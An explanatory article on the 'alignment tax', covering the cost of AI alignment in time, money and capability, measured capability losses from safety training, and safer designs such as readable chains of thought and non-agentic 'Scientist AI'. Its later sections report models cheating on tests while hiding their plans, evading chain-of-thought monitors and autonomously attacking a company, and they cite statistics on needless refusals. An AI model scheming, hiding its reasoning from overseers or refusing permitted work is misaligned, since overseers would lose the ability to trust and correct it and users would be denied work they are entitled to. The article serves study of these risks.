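# The cost of a serious AI alignment effort in time, money and capability, and whether it can be paid

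## What counts as a serious alignment effort, and how its cost is measured

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably try to do what their developers and users intend. Most of it now concerns frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. A small number of companies build these models by training a very large neural network on text, then training it further to behave as an assistant. Alignment work takes researchers, computing power and calendar time, and it can leave the finished system worse at something its customers want. Published figures for how long a careful effort takes range from about a month to ten years, in large part because people are estimating different things.

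The main reason to do more alignment work than today's products require is concern about more capable systems. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that power is useful for many goals, so a capable AI agent with goals nobody intended might have reason to resist shutdown, mislead its overseers or acquire resources without permission. If enough systems did this and people failed to correct them, AI systems could become the dominant actors on the planet. Carlsmith calls this loss of control. His main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

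### Three standards

Nobody can price an alignment effort without saying which AI systems it is for and how sure of them the developer has to be.

The least demanding standard is a model safe enough to sell. Customers have to find it useful, and it has to misbehave rarely enough that the developer can accept the consequences. InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that the company trained to follow instructions, gives some evidence of what meeting this standard costs. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from around the start of 2023, Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI, roughly guessed that this work cost 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. It took about nine months the first time, and three once the company had data and code to reuse.

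A higher standard applies to handoff, the point at which humans let AI systems run the development and alignment of their successors. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that these systems must not be scheming, meaning secretly working towards goals of their own. They must also do good work where humans cannot check the result, such as judging whether an alignment method will still hold in a smarter model. A commercial chatbot can be bad at this without any customer noticing. The systems need not be perfect, because sufficiently trustworthy AIs would put some of their effort into making the next generation more trustworthy. Redwood calls this starting condition a "Basin of Good Deference" and says nobody knows how hard it is to reach.

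The most demanding standard is high confidence that a superintelligence is safe. Carlsmith's earlier notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, count the problem as solved if a developer builds superintelligent agents, can draw on their main benefits and avoids a takeover, whether or not anyone could have shown beforehand that this would happen. The high-confidence standard also requires showing it beforehand. In a procedure on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, a team audits a model, rewinds the training when it finds warning signs, and repeats until the model appears well aligned "as best we can tell", which falls short of high confidence. Stopping there is sensible when people can undo a model's mistakes. With a superintelligence, people's best judgment may not be very good, and finding better ways to check could be a large part of the effort's cost.

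Many arguments about cost are really about which of these standards to apply. Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. It also quotes Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, as saying that companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors. Both can be right, because a 5% chance of extinction is much lower than Dalrymple's earlier estimate but still far above the risk people accept from a reactor.

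The standard does not explain every disagreement, though. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, argues that progress is smooth enough for developers to fail many times and learn from it. If so, repeatedly meeting the commercial standard might be enough all the way to superhuman AI. Leike, who now leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agrees that safeguards can improve step by step, but he described the work at that time as alignment "on easy mode" because the models were not yet really superhuman. Agreeing on a standard will not settle the factual question of whether methods that work below human level keep working above it. Dalrymple and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, also disagree about how hard the problem is. Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, but only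 with international coordination and heavy investment in safety, while Dalrymple arrives at about the same number with no further progress.

The month and the ten years are easier to reconcile because they cover different stages of the work. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by the time available: ten years under strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures them, and two to nine months if a leading company uses its own head start. Redwood's essay gives a tentative chance of over 90% that AI systems would manage the remaining risks with a head start of about one month. That month begins after handoff, and the estimate is conditional on the handoff having gone well. The ten years cover the work before handoff, at a pace that leaves time for checking.

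The shorter plans provide less safety. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft plan for a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals and willing to slow down for several months. The planners think takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan, and they expect real companies to do something much less reasonable. A company can therefore give up enough for its effort to count as serious and still be far from confident that the effort will succeed.

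### A difference from a baseline

The cost is usually called the alignment tax. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, came up with the idea, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, defines it as the extra cost of building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. The cost may be money, developer time, extra computing power or lost performance.

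The alignment tax can range from zero to total. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one and costs no more, so a developer has no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With a total tax, aligning a system destroys all of its usefulness, so a developer must choose between an unaligned AI and no benefit from AI. The Alignment Forum entry places the real tax somewhere between these extremes, which is a very wide range.

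Since the tax is a difference, it depends on the baseline, the unaligned system that the developer could have built instead. Leike's baseline is the raw pretrained model, a network that has learned from text but has not yet been trained to behave. Against that baseline the tax can be negative, because alignment can make the product better. A raw model merely continues text and is awkward to use. In OpenAI's evaluations, people on average preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to a raw GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when the raw model had worked examples in its prompt.

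Hardly anyone would try to sell the raw model, so a more realistic baseline is a model with the same training in helpfulness but fewer restrictions. Against that baseline, the measured cost can change sign. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and were more widely adopted, though Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways.

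Yudkowsky chose a third baseline in *Aligning adds time* (2017). He compared two whole projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources, one that cuts every possible corner and one that hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%. He proposed that the careful project would need at least 50% more serial time (time spent on steps that must follow one another) or two more years, whichever is less. If the careless project took two years, the careful one would take at least three, and if the careless project took four years or more, the careful one would take at least two years longer. He supports this only with analogies, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch and NASA software that cost a hundred times the usual amount per line, so the 50% is a considered guess. His estimate is compatible with the InstructGPT result, because a company could make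 its chatbot more popular by aligning it and still face years of extra work to align a superintelligence.

Even with the baseline settled, a single percentage can mislead. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) defines the tax as the ratio of safety work to capability work, both measured in dollars or researcher-months, so a 10% tax means one dollar on safety for every ten on capability. The required ratio varies with how capable the technology is and how much risk people will tolerate. Some problems stay solved with little ongoing overhead, as noisy signals did after error-correcting codes, while others, like computer security, need new work for as long as the technology advances. Cotton-Barratt expects the requirement for AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If he is right, the low tax on a current chatbot is a poor guide to the highest tax developers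 will have to meet.

### Capability, money and time

Leike divides the alignment tax into three types. A performance tax is the capability an aligned model loses compared with the unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, including researchers' time, compute and payments to the people who rate a model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the wall-clock time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

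Leike also converts lost performance into compute. If an aligned model needs T% more compute while running to regain the performance it had before alignment, its tax is T%. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. He puts the tax at 40% for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks. By his definition it should be 30%, because the unaligned model would have produced one of the four anyway.

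A made-up example shows how a developer can trade time, money and capability for one another. Suppose a raw model solves 80 of the 100 tasks on a test, and that safety training and the checks afterwards take 90 days and lower its score to 76. The developer then has several options.

| What the developer does | Days until release | Score | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the trained model as it is | 90 | 76 | none |
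| Has it produce two answers and keeps the better | 90 | 80 | double the running costs |
| Rents more machines to run the checks side by side | 60 | 76 | $20 million |
| Blocks every kind of request it has not yet checked | 30 | 65 | none |

Renting machines shortens the delay, and blocking requests allows a release two months sooner, but with a weaker model. Lost capability also converts into time. If the developer and its rivals both start at 80 points and the rivals gain two points a month, the rivals score 86 on day 90. A developer that releases a model scoring 76 that day is five months behind, three from the delay and two from the four lost points.

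These trades have limits. Leike lists seven sequential steps in training an assistant, from collecting prompts to the final human evaluations. More machines can shorten a step, but a team must still train a model before evaluating it. He adds that current techniques will eventually stop working on more capable models, so a faster version of today's process is a poor guide to the delay for later models.

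How much each kind of cost matters depends on the type of competition. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, similarly divided competitiveness into performance, cost and date. In one scenario he imagined, an AI project improves so fast that whoever starts first gains a decisive advantage, so a system twice as capable at half the price loses if it arrives 100 days late. If AI instead takes over the economy gradually across several decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, and price and performance determine which system wins.

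### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano distinguishes paying the tax from reducing it. Paying it means persuading companies and governments to bear the extra cost, or helping them coordinate so that they can. Reducing it means advancing the kinds of AI that are easier to align, or making existing kinds easier to align. The overview slide published with a talk in *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019) presents technical research as work on the size of the tax. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, read part of the slide's policy branch as improving the ability to pay.

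Carlsmith calls safety "adequately competitive" when the safety tax is low enough, given the actual competition, to avoid a loss of control. Meeting this standard is far easier than matching the most reckless developer imaginable, and how much easier depends on what competitors will agree to. According to the AI2040 summary, publishing a working alignment method does not help much if the tax stays high, because developers who are racing hard will not use it.

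The tolerable tax also depends on what the AI is used for. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can easily switch, but that a tenfold (1,000%) or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research inside a company. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax raises it to 11%. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes limiting the total cost by using expensive, very safe agents only for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. An agent ten times as expensive, used on 1% of equally sized tasks, adds 9% to the total cost. This approach works only if the developer can identify the risky tasks in advance.

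All of these figures are costs to a developer, which differ from the cost to society. Eyal and Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, describe the rewards from powerful models as private and the harms as "socialized". If $1 billion of safety work prevented an expected $20 billion of damage, of which only $500 million would fall on the developer, society would gain $19 billion on net but the developer would lose $500 million. Competition makes the developer's loss worse. In the model behind *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, whatever a developer spends on safety reduces what it can spend on performance, which determines how well it competes.

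A private cost can also exceed the social one. When a cautious developer loses $1 billion in sales to an equally good rival, the customers still get their product and the rival gets the money, so society loses very little unless the rival's product is more dangerous. The social cost is larger than the private one when a rule delays every developer by six months. No company falls behind another, though each loses some income while it waits, and everyone who would have used the better systems has to wait too.

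## How much capability a model loses in safety training

Lost performance is the easiest kind of alignment tax to measure. Researchers give a model the same tests before and after safety training, which here means training that changes how an existing model behaves, for example by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the score before minus the score after. A model that falls from 60 to 57 has a tax of 3 points, and one that rises from 60 to 62 has a tax of −2. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to train reasoning models without the loss, counts only falls, so a model that improves has no tax.

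Measured losses range from nothing to about half of a model's reasoning score. Much of the variation comes from differences in how researchers did the training.

### Early results

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of capability loss to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, who raised the possibility that aligned models would be weaker than raw ones. A year later, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported losses in InstructGPT, which they had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) describes their results on standard language tests as "minimal regressions".

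People preferred the smallest version of InstructGPT to a raw GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. The same training made the model much better at doing what people asked but slightly worse at some academic tests. OpenAI recovered part of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training, which takes extra computing power.

Yong Lin and colleagues made the first broad study of the trade-off in 2024. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), they found that training on human feedback reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was averaging the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from before and after this training. The averaged model keeps some of the new behaviour and some of the old ability.

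The same survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, concludes instead that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and should not assume that usefulness must fall. The later experiments mostly support this second view, though the best-known of them looks at first like strong evidence that the loss is inevitable.

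### A large loss in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, going through the set five times. They did this with two datasets. SafeChain's responses include long reasoning. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every response has the same short line of thought followed by an immediate refusal. They tested the model on competition mathematics, a broader set of mathematics problems and PhD-level science questions, and counted how often it gave a harmful answer to 1,000 new harmful questions.

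| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model, before safety training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight processors. It nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it removed more reasoning ability than the reasoning training had added. Huang and colleagues conclude that this trade-off seems unavoidable when a developer trains a model for reasoning first and safety afterwards.

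That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The safety data included no ordinary problems to help the model retain its ability to solve them, and DirectRefusal's thousand examples contained almost no reasoning. The model may well have learned to think less about everything, though the experiment does not isolate that cause. The safety test also counts only harmful answers, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score.

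Results on two other models suggest that there is no fixed ratio between safety gained and reasoning lost. Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek reasoning model's score on the science questions by only 1 point, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The SafeChain examples came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training does less damage when the examples resemble what the model already writes. LIMO32B lost 8 points after training on the same data, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

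### Smaller losses from better methods

Sun and colleagues looked for a way to make a model safer while avoiding most of the loss in capability. Each step of training adjusts the model's weights in a direction called the gradient. A step that makes the model safer may also change weights it needs for other work. Their method uses one or two hundred examples each of helpful and truthful answering to estimate which directions matter for general ability. It then removes the part of every safety step that lies along those directions. The directions shift as the model changes, so the method recalculates them every few steps.

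They tested this on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, with 10,000 safety examples. In the fullest version of the experiment, they trained each model on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The scores below are averages of their results over four safety tests and six tests of general ability.

| Model and training | Safety | General ability | Following exact instructions |
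|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 55.8 | 56.9 | 64.3 |
| Qwen, ordinary safety training | 88.4 | 51.8 | 51.9 |
| Qwen, with the new method | 87.8 | 55.0 | 64.0 |
| Llama, before | 62.7 | 49.3 | 67.3 |
| Llama, ordinary safety training | 79.7 | 43.1 | 43.3 |
| Llama, with the new method | 80.0 | 47.9 | 57.7 |

Ordinary safety training lowered general ability by 5 to 6 points, and the new method reduced that loss to between 1 and 2 points at about the same level of safety. The loss varied widely across skills. Llama lost 24 points in following exact instructions, such as a required format or length, but only 2 on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge. A developer who checked only MMLU would have thought the training had barely reduced the model's ability.

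These averages are a better guide than the headline "average gain", which rises from 34% to 43% for Qwen. That figure is the mean percentage change across all ten tests, so it mixes safety with capability and gives great weight to tests on which the model started near zero. A small change on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, accounts for 7.5 of the 9 points of improvement. Qwen answered 3.3% of the test's questions correctly before safety training, 0.5% after the ordinary kind and 3.0% after the new kind.

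Older remedies did less well in the same experiment. Averaging the weights, which had worked best for Lin and colleagues, restored much of Qwen's ability to follow instructions but lost a good deal of the safety. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, Llama's instruction-following score fell from 67 to 17. But Young cites a 2025 experiment by Yutao Mou and colleagues in which safety training with LoRA kept capability losses within 1%, so a remedy's success in one setting is weak evidence that it will work in another.

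In the simpler version of the experiment, which used only example answers, the new method increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. In Leike's terms, the developer swaps a performance tax for a development tax. This is usually a good trade, because the developer pays for training once, while a weaker model disappoints customers for as long as it is on sale.

Another approach starts much earlier, with the text from which a model first learns language. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to this text. They built several models with 6.9 billion parameters, using synthetic text for about 1% of the training data. They then put each model in thousands of imaginary situations and offered it two actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action would help an AI pursue almost any goal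 of its own, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

An ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and a model trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions about situations the documents did not cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. Most of the difference remained after the researchers gave both models the same training as assistants. The rates were then 34% and 9% with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

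The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only near the end of pretraining, the average fell to 47%, and most of the gain in alignment remained. These small losses are uncertain. Each version took about 20,000 hours of processor time, which was too much for the researchers to train several copies and see how much scores vary by chance. They also started from a mix of text that its makers had tuned for several of these tests, so almost any addition might have lowered the scores a little.

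### Who bears the loss

An average over English-language tests can hide losses in other languages. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested grammar in 101 languages by checking whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. Across six model families, average accuracy was 81.9% in the base models and 78.3% in the assistants trained from them. Accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points in the languages with the least text online and 3.3 in those with the most. But guessing gets half the answers right, and as a share of the accuracy above that level, the loss was about 18% in the languages with the least text and about 7% in those with the most.

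Chen and Jumelet call this a linguistic alignment tax, but it includes the effects of all the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, not just safety training. It also depends on how the models are tested. When they asked the models directly which sentence was correct, average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.6%.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to isolate the effect of safety training. They paired each of four widely used open models with a published copy that another developer had altered by removing from its weights the internal direction associated with refusing. They asked both versions, in English and five other languages, harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Another AI model judged which answer was more helpful. Their "safety cost" is the rate at which the judge preferred the altered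 copy's answer.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the loss is consistently larger for people who write in other languages than for English speakers. Their figures clearly support this for only two of the four models. The loss outside English was larger by 19.3 points for Gemma 3 and 10.9 for Qwen2.5, but by only 0.6 for Llama 3.3, and for Qwen3 it was 10.3 points smaller. The judge somewhat preferred longer answers, and when they compared only answers of similar length, the gaps for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 shrank to 13.3 and 8.0 points, which are still substantial.

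The word "cost" is misleading here, because in a check on three models the version with safeguards was more helpful in every language. It won 68% of comparisons in English, 64% in Chinese, 59% in Thai and 56% in Korean, where 50% would mean the two versions were equally helpful. It was more helpful even on questions chosen to provoke needless refusals, although removing the refusal direction may have damaged the other version somewhat. Yoon and colleagues also trained a cleaner pair from the same raw Qwen3 model, one with English safety data and one with ordinary instructions in its place. The version without safety data won 58% of the time in English but only 42% on average in the four other languages, so safety training made the model less helpful in English but apparently more helpful in the others.

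### Refusals are a different quantity

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, use "safety tax" in a different sense, to mean the extra refusals a model makes on sensitive questions compared with harmless ones. They asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones, a tax of 11.5 points. The highest tax for any model was 37.6 points.

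This number compares two kinds of question put to one finished model, so it does not measure how much the model lost in training. Zahraei and colleagues found that models often still have the knowledge they refuse to give. They looked at the probabilities a model gave to each possible answer when it refused. On the sensitive questions, these hidden answers were slightly closer to the country's survey responses than the answers the models gave freely. The result is based on 29 questions and weakened when the researchers added more.

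Over three successive stages of training, OLMo-32B's refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% and then 36%, while the accuracy of the answers it did give rose slightly. A test that counts every refusal as a failure would show a serious loss of capability. The refusals are a real loss for a customer who needs the answer, but a developer can fix them by changing what the model refuses, which takes much less work than restoring reasoning that training has destroyed.

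### A geometric theory of the tax

Young offers a theory of why safety training harms some abilities and not others, which none of these experiments explains. A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety and each capability have their own directions in this space. Safety training moves the model's internal state, and the further it moves along the safety direction, the safer the model becomes. If the same move carries it backwards along a capability direction, the model loses some of that capability.

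Everything then depends on the angle between the directions. Call the angle α, and let B be the furthest that training may move the state. Developers do limit this distance in practice, by penalising a model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. For a single capability, the largest safety gain S that is possible with a capability change C is

S = C cos α + sin α √(B² − C²)

Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies along the capability directions. With one capability, this is cos² α, a number between 0 and 1, where α is the angle between the two directions. If the developer allows no change in capability, the formula reduces to S = B sin α, or B√(1 − tax rate), which Young calls tax-free safety.

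Suppose B is 1, so that the largest possible safety gain is also 1. At an angle of 120 degrees, the cosine is −0.5 and the tax rate is 0.25. The developer can get a safety gain of 0.87 without losing any capability, but getting the rest means a capability loss of 0.5. Each further gain in safety also takes more capability than the one before. The first 0.25 of lost capability raises the safety gain from 0.87 to 0.96, and the next 0.25 adds only the last 0.04.

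| Angle | Tax rate | Safety with capability unchanged | Capability change at full safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.5 |

At 60 degrees the tax rate is again 0.25, but full safety raises capability by 0.5. The tax rate is the same because squaring the cosine removes its sign. From the tax rate alone, a developer can work out how much safety is available with capability held fixed and how much capability would change at full safety, but not whether that change would be a loss or a gain.

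Young's own text has this problem. It describes an angle of zero as an unavoidable trade-off, but at zero degrees the formula gives S = C, so safety and capability rise together. The unavoidable trade-off is at 180 degrees. Elsewhere Young allows for a "negative tax", where improving a capability also improves safety, so the theory can handle both cases. Reporting the cosine before squaring it would fix this and give a better sense of scale, because a tax rate of 0.01 sounds negligible but means a change in capability equal to a tenth of the whole budget.

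The theory also predicts how the tax rate changes in larger models. Young splits the rate into two parts. One part comes from crowding. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features partly overlap. This part is roughly the number of unrelated capabilities divided by the number of dimensions. With 100 such capabilities, it would be 0.025 in a model with 4,000 dimensions and about 0.006 in one with 16,000. It stops shrinking if the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions.

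The other part does not shrink, because it comes from the tasks themselves. Young's example is persuasive writing, which requires judging what readers believe and anticipating their objections. A manipulator needs the same skills. Knowledge of advanced chemistry may similarly overlap with knowledge of how to make dangerous compounds. If so, making the model larger will not let a developer remove the danger and keep the whole skill.

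Young proposes testing this by plotting the tax on each task across models of different sizes, but leaves the test to future work. Sun and colleagues found that Qwen models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points in following instructions after ordinary safety training on example answers. The loss does not shrink steadily as the models get larger, but this is a poor test because the theory applies to comparisons between models whose internal states have moved equally far, which Sun and colleagues did not measure.

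For now the theory is mainly a way to organise earlier results, and Young says those results would fit many other theoretical models equally well. One of them fits only loosely, because Young takes Huang and colleagues to have shown that reasoning suffers more than other abilities, but all three of their capability tests measured reasoning. The geometry also holds only for small changes and for average behaviour. Young expects the tax to be higher for a model that must stay safe against people deliberately trying to break it.

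### From refusals to the goals of agents

Most of this evidence comes from teaching fairly small open models to refuse. There are good reasons to doubt that the capability they lose predicts how much a capable agent would lose when trained to have the right goals.

Refusal seems to be unusually shallow. Deleting a single direction from a model's weights can remove most of it, as in the altered copies that Yoon and colleagues used, and *EvalSafetyGap* finds some evidence that later training changes refusals more readily than it changes knowledge or reasoning. The survey also warns against concluding that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. An agent's goals affect which plans it considers and what it does when a plan fails. Changing those goals may involve much more of the model, in which case it could lose more capability.

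Tice and colleagues came closest to measuring the right thing, since their questions were about deception and power-seeking. They also found direct evidence that a model can be trained to refuse harmful requests without its goals improving. Their model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose misaligned actions slightly more often after the later safety training than before it, which they attribute to that training being mostly about refusing toxic or dangerous requests. However, the models were only choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting, and they were too weak to work as agents. Tice and colleagues also caution against relying on the method alone to produce safe systems.

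A low measured tax can also mean that the training achieved less than it seemed to. A scheming model that understood the test would pick the aligned answer every time. Young's theory takes the safety direction as given and does not cover whether it is the right one. If the direction is wrong, a tax of zero means only that the training achieved something other than safety without reducing capability.

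Estimates of the capability loss could also be too high. People liked InstructGPT because it did what they asked, and an agent that works for hours needs that quality even more. An agent that follows the user's intentions and doesn't cheat on its tests would be both better aligned and easier to sell, so training for this part of alignment may well improve capability too. But customers reward only the good behaviour they can see, which leaves out much of what handoff requires.

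The experiments also provide limited evidence about frontier models. The largest model of publicly known size that researchers tested both with and without its safeguards has about 72 billion parameters. The capability tests consist of short questions, so they would miss a loss that appears only after hours of work. Outsiders cannot run the comparison on a closed model because only the developer has both versions.

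## What is given up by choosing a safer design

The last section covered losses from changing an existing model. A developer can also give up capability by choosing not to build the strongest system it could, or by building it and withholding some of its abilities from customers. Before-and-after tests can't measure most of this loss, because the stronger system often doesn't exist.

### Reasoning that people can read

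A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A developer can have people or another AI read it for signs that the model is about to do something it shouldn't. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Peter Wildeford, a policy director at a Washington think tank, reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*).

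*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why chain-of-thought monitoring works. Models built on the transformer, the standard design for language models, have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks. They also struggle to leave information out, even when told to.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Suppose a model cheats on programming exercises and writes down its plan to cheat. If the developer penalises the written plan, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not mentioning it, and the training rewards both equally. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company tries to avoid this by rewarding the results of the reasoning and leaving the reasoning itself ungraded, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Some indirect pressure remains,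 which Korbak also counts as a threat. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give more acceptable answers may also change its reasoning.

Leaving the reasoning alone means OpenAI cannot reward good steps or correct bad ones, which might have made the model better. OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning from customers. Pachocki says the company did this in o1-preview, an early reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to supervise the reasoning and only secondarily to stop rivals from training their own models on it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, OpenAI still shows customers only summaries, while Anthropic can return the full text. OpenAI's customers therefore have less information for checking how a model reached its answer.

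Until recently this restraint seemed to be working. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a person could follow several frontier models' reasoning on hard problems, and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. The models did well on both, but the paper did not test models that were trying to evade a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' limited control over their chains of thought as reassuring.

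Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's model card on a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

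OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But if the flagging depends on written reasoning, it may be less reliable for Astra, and part of the drop could come from Astra writing less down.

Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. The models now mix this reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, many of which the company has to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They are also becoming much smarter without writing out their reasoning, because the initial training on text has improved. He thinks better methods may overcome these problems, but OpenAI can't undo any of them just by accepting a slightly weaker product.

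A smaller model can usually work out less without writing, so a developer could keep more of the reasoning readable by using a smaller model and letting it reason at greater length. Suppose a large model costs $10 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, at a cost of 1 cent. A smaller model costs $4 per million but needs 5,000 tokens, so the same answer costs 2 cents. That is a tax of 100%, which the developer pays on every problem. The customer also waits longer, and some problems will be too hard for the smaller model however much it writes.

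### Systems that predict but do not act

A more drastic choice is to do without agents, meaning AI systems that act in the world to achieve goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that is intelligent but has no goals and can only estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

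The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

A theory gets more weight the better it fits the data, and exponentially less the longer its description is. Suppose two theories fit equally well. The simpler one predicts that a proposed action is safe, and the other, which takes three more bits to describe, predicts serious harm. If each extra bit halves a theory's weight, the second theory has an eighth of the first's weight, and the probability of harm is 1/9, or about 11%. A system that relied on the best theory alone would classify the action as safe, but a Scientist AI that blocks anything with more than a 1% chance of serious harm would stop it.

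Such a system could help a researcher choose between hypotheses or design an experiment. It could not run the laboratory, negotiate a contract or keep a software project going for a week, because someone else would have to take every step. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the idea, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that separate, auditable code would handle actions such as searching or using tools. This would recover some of the lost usefulness, but it might not recover much, because an agent's value comes largely from deciding for itself what to do next.

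Users could also bypass the restriction. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carry out the answers and report back what happened. They propose using another copy of the system to refuse dangerous questions, along with laws and security measures. The design therefore gives up less capability than it first appears to, but it is also less safe unless someone controls how people use it.

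Many people would still want an agent. A company that hopes to save on wages needs a system that finishes the job, and armed forces want systems that give them an advantage over an enemy. Pachocki wants powerful AI to defend against rogue agents in real time, which may be too fast for a person to approve each step. OpenAI is building an automated AI researcher because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. In an interview summarised in Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio concedes that most leading companies are still pursuing agents, under pressure to make money quickly and cut costs.

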